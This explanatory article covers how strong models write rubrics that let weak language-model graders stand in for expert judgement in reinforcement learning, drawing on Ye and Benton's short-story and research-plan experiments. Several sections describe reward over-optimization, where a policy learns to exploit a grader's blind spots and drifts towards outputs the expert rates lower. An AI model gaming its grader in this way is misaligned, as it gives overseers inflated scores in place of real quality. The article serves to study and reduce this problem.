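# Using rubrics to bring weak AI graders into line with expert judgement

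## The problem and the terms: expert judgement, weak graders and rubrics

A rubric is a set of written criteria and scoring instructions that a grader follows when judging a piece of work. Schools and universities use rubrics so that different markers give similar marks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now give rubrics to other language models to score outputs. The score serves as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, so what the model learns depends heavily on what the grader rewards.

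Few people can tell a sound experiment from a wasteful one, or a good short story from a slick one, and their grading is slow and expensive. A small language model costs little to run but judges less well. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests several ways of passing expert judgement on to a cheap grader. In one of them, a strong model uses a handful of expert gradings to write a rubric for the cheap grader to follow.

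The *policy* is the model being trained. The *weak grader* is the cheap model that assigns its rewards, which papers also call a proxy reward model, a training verifier or a judge. The *expert grader* is the trusted but expensive source of judgement that the weak grader should imitate. Many experiments use a *stand-in expert*, a strong language model that fills this role instead of a human.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

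A program can mark a maths problem by comparing the policy's final answer with a stored one, and it can mark computer code by running tests on it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the resulting reward as match(*y*, *ŷ*), which equals 1 if the output *ŷ* agrees with the known answer *y* and 0 otherwise. The check takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

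Neither of Ye and Benton's tasks allows this sort of check. In the first, the policy receives a topic of one to five words and writes a story of about 1,000 words. Very different stories could all be excellent, so there is no stored answer to compare them with, and the things a program can count (length, spelling, whether the topic appears) leave out most of what a reader cares about. In the second, the policy receives a research proposal on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that a single researcher could finish in about a week. A plan can be complete, feasible and clearly written and still test the wrong thing. Running the experiment would take the week and still not show whether a different one would have been more informative.

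Ye and Benton address a shortage of expert time. An expert could grade any given story or plan well, but training uses far more stories and plans than experts could ever read. Other tasks are too hard for any human to assess, such as reviewing a million lines of extremely complicated code from a system more able than its reviewers. For those tasks, researchers have proposed methods like debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge.

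When Ye and Benton trained their policies directly on the stand-in expert's scores, the runs used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. In the story setting, each training step uses eight prompts with eight stories each, or 64 gradings, so 100,000 gradings cover about 1,560 steps. If a human expert needed fifteen minutes per story, grading for the whole run would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work. The expert could not grade the stories in advance, because the policy changes at every step and the stories for step 1,000 do not exist until training reaches that step.

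### How training uses the scores

The experiments train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, the grader scores each one, and the procedure compares each score with the group's average. How far an output lies above or below that average is its *advantage*. The usual version, in the notation of *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

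$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$ and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods compare each score with one predicted by a second model, called a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy, so removing it saves a good deal of computing.

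This means that the general level of a grader's scores doesn't matter, because adding twenty points to every story's score leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the differences within a group carry information, so a grader that gives all eight stories an 88 leaves the training procedure nothing to learn from. *OR Else* (2026) lists the diversity of rewards among the factors that determine how informative the advantages are.

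### Reward alignment

A weak grader can therefore be useful without ever matching the expert's scores. It has to place outputs to the same prompt in roughly the expert's order, with roughly the expert's spacing. Ye and Benton measure this with the correlation between the two graders' advantages, averaged over prompts, and this quantity is what *reward alignment* means here:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{weak}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{weak}} \mid x]}\right]$$

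Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is one of the policy's outputs to it, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The fraction is the Pearson correlation across the outputs to one prompt, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. A value of 1 means the advantages agree up to scale, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means the weak grader tends to prefer outputs that the expert marks down.

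Suppose that both graders score four stories on the same topic.

| Story | Expert's score | Deviation from mean (55) | Weak grader's score | Deviation from mean (88) | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +15 | 90 | +2 | 30 |
| B | 60 | +5 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | −5 | 89 | +1 | −5 |
| D | 40 | −15 | 85 | −3 | 45 |

The products add up to 70. The squared deviations add up to 500 for the expert and 14 for the weak grader, so the correlation is 70 / √(500 × 14), or about 0.84. The weak grader's scores are 33 points higher on average and span five points, compared with thirty for the expert's. Neither difference lowers the correlation, and neither would do much harm in training, since GRPO subtracts the mean and rescales the spread.

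The expert scores story C below average, with a GRPO advantage of −0.45, but the weak grader scores it above average, at +0.53. Training on the weak grader's scores would push the policy towards story C, when the expert's scores would push it away. So the weak grader can put one story in four on the wrong side of the average even when its scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the expert's.

The averaging over prompts matters too. Both graders might prefer stories about the sea to stories about offices, but disagree completely about which sea story is best. If all the scores were pooled, the graders would seem to agree, but GRPO never compares a sea story with an office story, so it would receive no useful guidance. Ye and Benton warn of this bias in correlations between raw scores. They also found that a clean measurement of reward alignment takes on the order of 1,000 samples, which uses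 up some of the available expert gradings. The measurement helps predict the effect of training because, under simplifying assumptions, a positive correlation implies that training on the weak grader's scores will at first raise the expert's scores as well.

### Over-optimization

The forecast holds for the policy's current outputs, but training changes them. *Over-optimization* is the stage at which the weak grader's scores keep rising while the expert grader's scores fall. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

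Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. The gold model said which of two outputs it preferred, smaller proxy models learned from these comparisons, and a policy then trained against a proxy while the gold model kept the true score. The gold score went up and later came down. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

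$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the initial policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The size of the proxy had almost no effect on $\alpha$. Larger proxies did better because their $\beta$ was smaller, which means that the policy could move further before the gold score turned down.

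Ordinary random error is not enough to explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved random error, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. Since it did fall, either the random error was not of this kind or the proxy's errors followed a pattern that training could exploit. The distinction matters for weak graders because averaging several grades for each story reduces random error but not systematic blind spots, which a rubric is meant to correct.

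More training data for the proxy helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Where data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. This law and the earlier curves describe proxies that learn from pairs of outputs to give a bare number. There is no strong reason to expect the same constants for a language model that reads a rubric and reasons before it scores. Ye and Benton did, however, observe the same rise and fall with graders guided only by a prompt. Their remedy is to stop when the expert's scores drop and make a *rubric update*, which replaces the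 weak grader's rubric with one that draws on fresh expert gradings of the policy's current outputs.

### Sandwiching and the stand-in expert

Detecting over-optimization requires expert scores during training, and these are in short supply. Ye and Benton get around this by using a stand-in expert, in a set-up adapted from a design known as *sandwiching*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, from a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the original design, a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. A language model may, for instance, have absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of medical nonsense. A group of non-clinicians then tries to get reliably good advice from it without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.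 Clinicians come in only at the end, to judge how well the non-clinicians did. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with exam questions and timed reading questions, and people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant alone or the same people unaided. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to non-experts who direct a model to build software.

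Ye and Benton keep the gap in ability but drop the ban on expert help. In their story experiments, the policy is Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and the stand-in expert is Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic. For research plans, the policy is Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stand-in expert is Claude Opus 4.5. In both cases, the weak grader is the model that the policy starts from. Training uses the expert's gradings directly, and Ye and Benton count how many. Success would show that training can work with less expert judgement, whereas the original design aimed to show that it can work without any.

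Replacing the human expert with a model makes the setup less realistic, and Ye and Benton call it a simplification. Claude Opus 4.1 is a somewhat noisy grader, and its scores for a single story have a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100. But it is one model working from one prompt, whereas human experts differ in taste and training. It may also be easier for a weak language model to imitate another language model than to imitate a person.

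### Performance gap recovered

What the stand-in offers in return is a ceiling. Because it can grade 100,000 outputs, the experimenters can find out how far the policy would improve if expert judgement were plentiful, and then state what share of that improvement a cheaper method obtains. This share is the *performance gap recovered*, a measure from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In the form that Ye and Benton use, with $S$ for the expert's average score of the policy's outputs,

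$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{cheap method}} - S_{\text{before training}}}{S_{\text{trained on expert scores}} - S_{\text{before training}}}$$

Training on expert scores added 39 points on the stories and 18 on the research plans. A method that adds 13 points on the stories or 6 on the plans has therefore recovered a third of the gap for that task.

Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weak ones, and a score of zero in their work means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher. For Ye and Benton, zero means that the policy is no better than before training. A weak grader with no rubric can therefore already recover part of the gap, so the fair test of a rubric is whether the grader recovers more with it than without it. The top of Ye and Benton's scale is also a matter of judgement. Long training on expert scores led to mode collapse, in which the outputs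 lose their variety, so they chose by hand where to cut the run off. A score of 100 per cent means doing as well as that run, and better stories may well be possible.

### One rubric for the task, or one list per prompt

The word "rubric" covers two rather different things in this literature. Ye and Benton's main rubrics are general: the weak grader uses the same text for every story, awards points under each heading and adds them up to a total between 0 and 100. Gunjal and colleagues, who work on medical and scientific questions, give each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. Their basic formula for the reward is

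$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They set the weight at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Take a list with one criterion of each type. An answer that misses only the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. With a single criterion, agreement with the known answer, the formula turns back into the automatic check for a maths problem. Gunjal and colleagues also test a variant in which the grader sees the whole list and settles on one overall score itself.

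A general or a specific rubric can use either points or yes/no criteria. Ye and Benton also tried separate rubrics for each prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues tried one fixed list of yes/no criteria for all prompts. Writing a list for one prompt requires knowing what a good answer to that prompt contains, and Gunjal and colleagues had language models derive most of their lists from reference answers. A short story has no reference answer, but Ye and Benton have the expert's *grading trace* for each story, meaning everything the grader writes about it: the critique, the deliberation over the score and the score itself. They can condense a set of traces into a rubric, or they can paste a few complete traces into the weak grader's prompt as *few-shot examples* and leave it to infer the standard.

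## Short stories: how a strong model writes a rubric for a weak grader

In the story experiments, Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 read a few of its own grading traces and turn them into rubrics for Qwen3-8B. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes the stories and another grades them. Training changes only the writer, so the grader behaves differently only when Ye and Benton change its prompt.

### The task and its two reference points

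Ye and Benton train the policy on 500 topics and evaluate it on another 150. Each step uses eight topics, so one pass through the training set takes about 62 steps, and a run of 100,000 graded stories covers each topic about 25 times. They leave out the KL penalty, a common term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the initial model, so little besides the grader's scores keeps the stories readable.

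Both graders score from 0 to 100. Ye and Benton's prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 describes a critic who insists on logical coherence and sound technique, dislikes clichés, open philosophizing and overwrought prose, and has no preference among themes. The critique must cite specific passages. They ask for scores precise enough that a difference of even one or two points is meaningful.

Opus doesn't achieve this because its scores have noise of four to five points. If the errors are normally distributed, Opus will correctly order two stories that truly differ by one point only about 56 per cent of the time, and two that differ by ten points about 94 per cent of the time. Training can still work with this much noise because random errors largely cancel over thousands of groups.

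Training directly on the expert's scores produced a 39-point gain, which is the upper reference point. For the lower one, Ye and Benton gave the weak grader the same prompt as the expert and trained the policy on the weak grader's scores. The policy recovered 8 per cent of the gap, about 3 points, before over-optimization set in.

Both graders had the same instructions, so the difference between 39 points and 3 comes from how well they apply them. Qwen3-8B's instructions list clichés and incoherence as faults, yet its scores soon lead the policy away from what Opus prefers. A rubric that only repeated the expert's values would probably add little, so the rubric has to specify where the weak grader should look and what it should count.

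Human readers might not prefer the stories that Opus scores highly. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit with known human preferences. The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human choice 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 is a later model and may do better, and Reddit users are not professional editors. Still, a 39-point rise on Opus's scale is better evidence that the policy has learned to write stories Opus scores highly than that people would enjoy the stories more.

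### How Opus writes a rubric

Opus writes each rubric in response to one long prompt. Ye and Benton begin the prompt by explaining that the rubric should help a weak model match an expert's scores and, above all, capture why one story deserves a higher score than another. They then give Opus ten stories, each with its topic, the weak grader's complete trace and the expert's complete trace.

Opus gets the weak grader's traces so that it can identify the grader's mistakes. From the expert's traces alone, Opus could describe what makes a story good. By comparing the two sets, it can also find where the weak grader praised a metaphor that the expert found empty, or noticed a plot hole but barely lowered the score. The rubric needs an instruction about what to look for if the grader missed a fault, and a heavier penalty if the grader noticed the fault but excused it.

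Opus first analyses each story in turn, comparing the two critiques and the weight each grader gives to different qualities. It then brainstorms criteria and weights, focusing on blind spots that recur across the stories. Next, it consolidates these into a rubric with a maximum of 100 points, explaining what to look for under each criterion and how to score it. Last, it writes a complete grading prompt, with gaps for the topic and the story, that the experimenters can give to Qwen3-8B as it stands. The prompt must tell the weak grader to reason in writing about the story and the rubric before adding up the points. Ye and Benton also tell Opus not to mention the expert in the prompt, presumably so that the weak grader focuses on the story instead of speculating about someone else's opinion.

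*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) describes an earlier way to draft criteria from graded examples. A model drafts many sets of criteria from random samples of human expert scores, keeps the sets that correlate best with the experts, and revises them using examples they led it to score wrongly. Ye and Benton show the rubric writer the weak grader's mistakes from the start, and they supply the reasoning behind each score as well as the score. They also have to deal with a policy whose stories keep changing, whereas the earlier method uses a fixed set of human scores.

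Throughout the prompt, Ye and Benton direct Opus towards relative scores, and they forbid general advice about the range in which scores should fall. The weak grader scored stories A to D 33 points higher than the expert on average, but its real mistake was to score story C above story B although the expert prefers B. A rubric line such as "most stories deserve between 50 and 60" might bring the average down, but it wouldn't correct that mistake. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the advantages unchanged, and bunching scores inside the recommended range would produce more ties.

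Ye and Benton also want very explicit instructions for working out the total. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, ran into the problem these instructions address when they had language models mark the written part of the Brazilian bar exam. The models used the official mark scheme, which divides each answer into parts worth as little as 0.10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave scores outside the permitted range, failed to compute final scores properly and scaled its marks inconsistently. Pires and colleagues switched to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and its marks correlated strongly with those of human examiners. Ye and Benton's weak grader also writes out its reasoning first, which should help. But an arithmetic error can do more harm in their setting than in an exam with a pass mark, because stories by the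 same policy on the same topic may be only a few points apart. An error of five points can then reverse their order.

### An invented rubric and two invented stories

The rubric, stories and scores in this example are invented, but the weakness the rubric addresses is real. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate variations on a plain passage about a man walking down a street in the rain. He added technical jargon, bodily references and film-noir atmosphere, and the models gave high ratings even to almost meaningless versions. Heilig's work has not yet been peer-reviewed, and he tested OpenAI's models, not Qwen3-8B. But if a weak grader had the same weakness, a policy could quickly learn to write that way.

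Suppose the topic is "night ferry". In one story, a deckhand finds a hearing aid on a bench and announces it over the loudspeaker, which its owner cannot hear. He walks the decks until he comes to an old man who doesn't turn round when he calls. The search makes him miss the docking call, and the captain fines him a day's pay. The prose is plain, and the narrator remarks once that some people have to be looked for.

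In the other story, a woman crosses the strait to scatter her brother's ashes. The narrator calls the sea "a cathedral of unfinished hours" and explains in four separate sentences what memory is. The dead brother buys a coffee on deck, and nobody finds it odd. The woman throws the urn overboard, but two paragraphs later it is in her lap. The story ends with a reflection on tides.

With the expert's own prompt, the weak grader gives the hearing-aid story 82 and the ashes story 88, which it praises for lyrical depth. The expert gives them 64 and 38. After seeing several disagreements of this kind, the rubric writer produces four criteria:

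| Criterion | Instructions to the weak grader | Hearing-aid story | Ashes story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events (30 points) | Start at 30. Take off 10 for each event that contradicts an earlier one without explanation. Do not go below 0. | 30 | 10 |
| Sentences (25 points) | Copy out the five most elaborate sentences. Give 5 points for each one that conveys a definite fact about a person, an object or an event. | 20 | 10 |
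| Message (25 points) | Start at 25. Take off 5 for each sentence that states the story's message outright. Do not go below 0. | 20 | 5 |
| Ending (20 points) | Give 20 if the ending results from something a character chose to do, 10 if it results from chance, and 0 if it only sums up a mood or a theme. | 20 | 0 |
| Total | Add the four numbers. | 90 | 25 |

The weak grader now ranks the two stories in the same order as the expert. If GRPO compared only these two, the ashes story's advantage would change from +1 to −1. The totals of 90 and 25 are far from the expert's 64 and 38, but this doesn't matter because both pairs of scores give the same advantages.

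The weak grader now makes several small judgements instead of one broad one, though its taste hasn't improved. A small model may well make these small judgements more reliably, and some of them are close to counting. The grader can also make some errors without changing a story's rank. If it overlooked the returning urn and accepted two more of the empty sentences, the ashes story would get 45 and still come second.

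However, the same rubric gives full marks to a story in which a man makes a cup of tea, drinks it and decides to wash the cup. No event contradicts another, every sentence conveys a fact, nobody states a message, and the ending results from a choice. None of the ten stories Opus read was like this, so nothing prompted Opus to add a criterion that would penalize it. A policy trained on the rubric for long enough could drift towards such stories, which the expert would mark down.

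A weak grader may also be unable to recognize some qualities, however carefully a rubric describes them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compares how judges of different ability apply rubrics to writing by expert humans and by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. In all three kinds of writing tested, a weak judge could not tell the human work from the model's even with a rubric. Rubrics optimized for one strong judge also worked for another strong judge. A rubric that works well with Opus may therefore be of no use to Qwen3-8B, so it has to be tested by having Qwen3-8B grade with it.

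### From twenty candidates to a training run

To choose their rubrics, Ye and Benton have Opus write 20 candidate grading prompts. The weak grader tries them out on 800 outputs that the expert has also graded. Ye and Benton then compute each candidate's reward alignment and combine the best three.

During training, the reward for a story is the average of six gradings by the weak grader. If their random errors are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of √6, about 2.4. Combining three rubrics may also help a little with systematic blind spots, because a story that scores too well due to a gap in one rubric may not benefit from gaps in the others. The tea story would lose points under any rubric with a criterion for tension or surprise.

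Training then runs for 50 steps, during which the policy writes 3,200 stories and the weak grader produces 19,200 gradings. The expert grades a sample of 100 outputs. Training continues with the same rubrics unless the expert's average score has fallen, in which case Ye and Benton update the rubrics and resume training from the last saved version of the policy.

Checking 100 outputs can reveal a collapse in quality but may miss a slow decline. Suppose the true quality of the stories has a standard deviation of ten points. With the expert's own noise included, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.6. A fall of three points between checks would only just stand out from the noise, and a fall of one point would not. With the expert's own prompt, the weak grader produced a total gain of only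 about three points, so a similar gain could disappear before any single check clearly showed the decline.

The selection step also has a gap. Ye and Benton measure reward alignment on 800 stories that the policy has already written, and none of these exploit the new rubrics yet. Two candidate rubrics might score equally well on these stories, even if the policy would learn to exploit one much sooner than the other. The later checks exist partly to catch this.

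### Where the expert gradings go

Most of the expert's work goes into measuring and checking rubrics. The times below assume a human expert who needs fifteen minutes per story.

| Purpose | Expert gradings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for one rubric | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| Examples for 20 rubrics, if no two share a story | 200 | 50 hours |
| Measuring the candidates' reward alignment | 800 | 200 hours |
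| One check during training | 100 | 25 hours |

A run of 200 steps with a single round of rubric writing needs 800 gradings for selection and 400 across four checks. The examples for the rubrics add between 10 and 200, depending on how many stories the candidates share. Writing the rubrics therefore takes at most a seventh of the gradings, and possibly less than 1 per cent. Training directly on the expert's scores for 200 steps would take 12,800 gradings.

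Ten stories can be enough for writing a rubric because each trace contains a lot of text. If the expert complains about unexplained events in four of the ten stories, Opus can turn that complaint into a criterion. Measuring the correlation between the graders takes more stories. If the true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from ten stories has a standard error of about 0.3, so a useless rubric could easily score higher than a very good one. With 800 stories, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

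Small samples are even riskier when choosing the best of many candidates, because the winner is often the one with the luckiest sample. If 20 rubrics were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measurement would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. That overestimate would be more than 0.5 with ten stories per rubric and about 0.06 with 800. If all the rubrics are tested on the same stories, their errors are partly shared and the overestimate is smaller, but ten stories would still be far too few.

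Noise in the expert's scores also limits how closely a weak grader can match them. Suppose the true quality of stories on one topic has a standard deviation of six points, and the expert's noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Even a weak grader that knew the true quality of every story would then have a correlation of only 0.8 with the expert's scores. Having the expert grade each story several times would raise this limit but leave fewer gradings for new stories.

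The imbalance matters little when the expert is a language model. A human critic, however, could provide the material for a rubric in a morning but would then need five working weeks to grade enough stories to choose between candidate rubrics. A team might prefer to test a handful of candidates on 200 stories. The standard error would be about 0.06, which is small enough to rule out the bad rubrics but too large to separate the good ones. Even with the full set of stories, rubrics and few-shot examples need far less expert time than direct training. Ye and Benton put the reduction at up to fiftyfold, which would bring 100,000 gradings down to about 2,000, or 500 hours of a human expert's time.

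### The expert writes its own rubric

Claude Opus 4.1 grades the stories as the expert and also writes the rubrics that describe the expert's judgement, which probably makes the rubrics better than they would be for a human expert. A critique always leaves things out. If a trace contains the remark that an ending feels unearned, the rubric writer has to work out what would have earned it. Opus does this using its own ideas about endings, which are likely to be the ideas behind the remark. A model working from a human critic's notes would also use its own ideas, but the critic might not share them, so the model could write a clear and sensible rubric for something the critic doesn't care about.

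*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) studies how to learn reusable rubrics from the comments that teachers, supervisors and colleagues leave on particular passages of a document, a problem closer to the human case. The learned rubrics predicted comments better than methods that used no rubric or looked up similar past comments, and they helped language models revise documents. But a model had generated some of the test comments from existing rubrics, so those comments had a definite set of criteria to recover. A human critic who has never written down any criteria may not apply the same ones from one story to the next.

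To estimate Opus's advantage, one could give the same ten stories and traces to a strong model from another developer and compare the reward alignment of the resulting rubrics. Repeating the whole experiment with the original expert has become harder because Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its own platforms on 5 August 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Partner platforms set their own dates. Anyone who uses another model as the stand-in expert will have to measure both reference points again, since the gains of 39 and 3 points are on Opus 4.1's scale.

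## Short stories: what rubric updates and few-shot examples did

With rubrics, the weak grader Qwen3-8B recovered up to 35 per cent of the performance gap, or about 14 of the 39 points gained by training directly on the expert's scores. Without a rubric, it recovered about 3 points. Ye and Benton ran four rounds, each with new rubrics followed by more training. They used about 3,000 expert gradings in total, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used. A human expert who takes fifteen minutes per story would still need 750 hours to grade that many, or almost nineteen working weeks.

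### Most of the gain came in the first round

The first rubrics, which Opus wrote from stories the policy produced before training, accounted for nearly all of the gain in the expert's average score. In later rounds, Opus wrote new rubrics from gradings of the policy's latest stories, but that score barely rose. Some of the later rubrics had reasonable reward alignment when training on them began, but the policy quickly over-optimized against them.

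Stopping after one round would therefore have saved a good deal of expert time. If the first round lasts 350 steps, it needs between 1,510 and 1,700 gradings, or about half of the 3,000. The rest are too few to choose rubrics three more times with 800 new gradings each, so the later rounds presumably reused old ones. The procedure allows this because Ye and Benton store all the expert's gradings and draw on them when they measure reward alignment. However, some stored stories may come from an earlier version of the policy, and a rubric could do well on those and still be poor at telling the current stories apart.

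In the later rounds, the weak grader's scores were close to their maximum even straight after a rubric update, which leaves very little signal for training. Suppose the average of six gradings has a random error of 1.5 points, and the real differences between stories on one topic, judged by the rubric, have a standard deviation of 6 points. Real differences then account for 94 per cent of the variance in the scores. If all the stories move up towards 100 and the standard deviation of the real differences shrinks to 1 point, that share falls to 31 per cent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the advantages are as large as before and the policy changes just as much at each step, but mostly in response to noise.

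### Why new rubrics did not restore the agreement

Ye and Benton also measured reward alignment at the start of training and again at step 350. By then, the policy had trained against the first grader, and they had made new grading prompts from fresh expert gradings. Even with the new prompts, alignment was generally lower than at the start. They interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a grader, it becomes increasingly hard to adjust the grader's judgement by changing its prompt.

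They don't test why this happens, but it seems likely that the first rubrics point the weak grader to faults it can recognize once it knows where to look, and training then removes those faults from the stories. The faults that still separate bad stories from good ones may be ones that Qwen3-8B cannot recognize under any description, so a second rubric could describe them accurately and still not help.

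The trained policy's stories may also be more alike, which would lower the correlation even for an excellent grader. If the true spread of the stories halved from 6 points to 3, the expert's noise would limit even a perfect grader to a correlation of about 0.55, down from 0.8. This could explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. When Ye and Benton retrained a grader on the expert's scores instead of rewriting its prompt, each update sharply raised its alignment on the policy's current stories, so the stories still differed in ways that a grader of this size could learn to detect.

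Some damage may also have carried over from one round to the next. Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse, which is why they check for it so often. But a check interrupts training only if the expert's score has dropped by at least one standard deviation. A mildly over-optimized policy would pass, and training with the next rubrics would then have to undo old habits as well as instill new ones.

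### Complete gradings as examples

A rubric is Opus's summary of what the expert cares about, so it can leave out something important. Ye and Benton therefore also gave the weak grader five of the expert's gradings in full, each with its story, critique and score. One version put all five into a single prompt. The other presented them as earlier turns of a conversation, as if the expert's gradings were the weak grader's own previous answers.

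Neither version worked well. Some sets of examples gave high reward alignment at first, but the policy over-optimized against them faster than against rubrics. Replacing the examples after the first round barely raised alignment.

It isn't obvious why alignment should fall faster with examples than with rubrics when both start at similar levels. The form of the instructions may matter, though the experiments don't establish this. The invented rubric for the ferry stories makes the grader look for contradictions in every story it reads. A critique of a returning urn shows the grader one contradiction in one story, and the grader has to infer that it should look for others. This may be enough while the policy's stories still resemble the five examples, but once training has changed those stories, the examples give no instructions for the new ones. Length could also be a problem, since the five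 example stories alone run to about 5,000 words before the grader reaches the one it has to score.

### Separate examples for every topic

Examples did much better when they matched the topic. In another set of runs, Ye and Benton gave the weak grader a different prompt for each topic, based on two, four or six expert gradings of stories on that topic. They tried this with complete gradings and with rubrics, for four rounds each. The complete gradings recovered around 35 per cent of the gap with about 5,000 expert gradings, while the rubrics recovered very little.

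These runs also differ from the earlier ones in that Ye and Benton did not write several candidate prompts per topic and keep the best.

| What the weak grader reads | Matches the topic | Best of several candidates | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubrics | No | Yes | Up to 35% |
| Five general examples | No | Yes | Little |
| A rubric for each topic | Yes | No | Little |
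| Examples for each topic | Yes | No | About 35% |

Rubrics worked when they were general and failed when they were specific, while the opposite was true of examples. Neither the format nor the match with the topic explains these results alone.

This may be because the two formats need different things from the expert's gradings. To write a useful rubric, Opus has to find recurring faults, which is hard to do from two stories about a night ferry. If both critiques mention weak dialogue, the rubric may give dialogue a large share of the points, even if the next eight ferry stories differ mainly in their endings. For general rubrics, Opus reads ten stories on various topics, and the test on 800 stories removes the rubrics that generalize badly. The topic-specific rubrics were not tested this way.

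An example, by contrast, is most useful when it is close to the story being graded. If the weak grader has read the expert's 64 for the hearing-aid story and 38 for the ashes story, it can place a third ferry story above, below or between them. The same two gradings are much less help in deciding which of two beekeeper stories is better. It may also be harder for the policy to find a single trick that works on 500 different grading prompts, but this can't be the main reason, because the rubrics for each topic had the same advantage and still failed.

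Ye and Benton regained some alignment each time they replaced the topic-specific examples, which did not happen with the general ones. The expert's score still levelled off after a couple of rounds, then fell sharply at step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

Two gradings for each of 500 topics make 1,000 per round and 4,000 over four rounds. A team that wanted to stop before the collapse would need more expert gradings, because these runs did not include the regular checks for over-optimization that the general rubrics had. General rubrics therefore look more efficient, since they closed the same share of the gap with about 3,000 gradings, including those for the checks. The results are otherwise too close to show which method is better, because Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and runs with identical data but different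 seeds varied considerably.

### Few-shot grading without a policy in training

Examples have worked better in studies where nobody trains a model against the grader. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students and marked by two humans. For each question, the models were given two worked examples, with marks and explanations from Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader in the study. The average error of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 4.50 to 3.34 points out of 35, and that of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite fell from 3.34 to 3.03. The two humans differed by 2.61 points on average. On a second exam, in machine learning and marked out of about 65, examples cut Qwen3-Coder-30B's error from 11.12 to 5.84 points.

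The exam set-up is close to the one that worked for short stories, since a strong model supplied the gradings and every example answered the same question as the work to be marked. But part of the improvement would not help in training, because it came from raising the general level of the marks, which makes exam marks more accurate but leaves every advantage unchanged. With examples, Qwen3-Coder-30B's marks went from 2.70 points too low on average to 1.77 too low, and Flash-Lite's went from 1.78 too low to 1.09 too high. The students had also handed in their work before any model marked it, so the exam could not show how long the better agreement would last under training.

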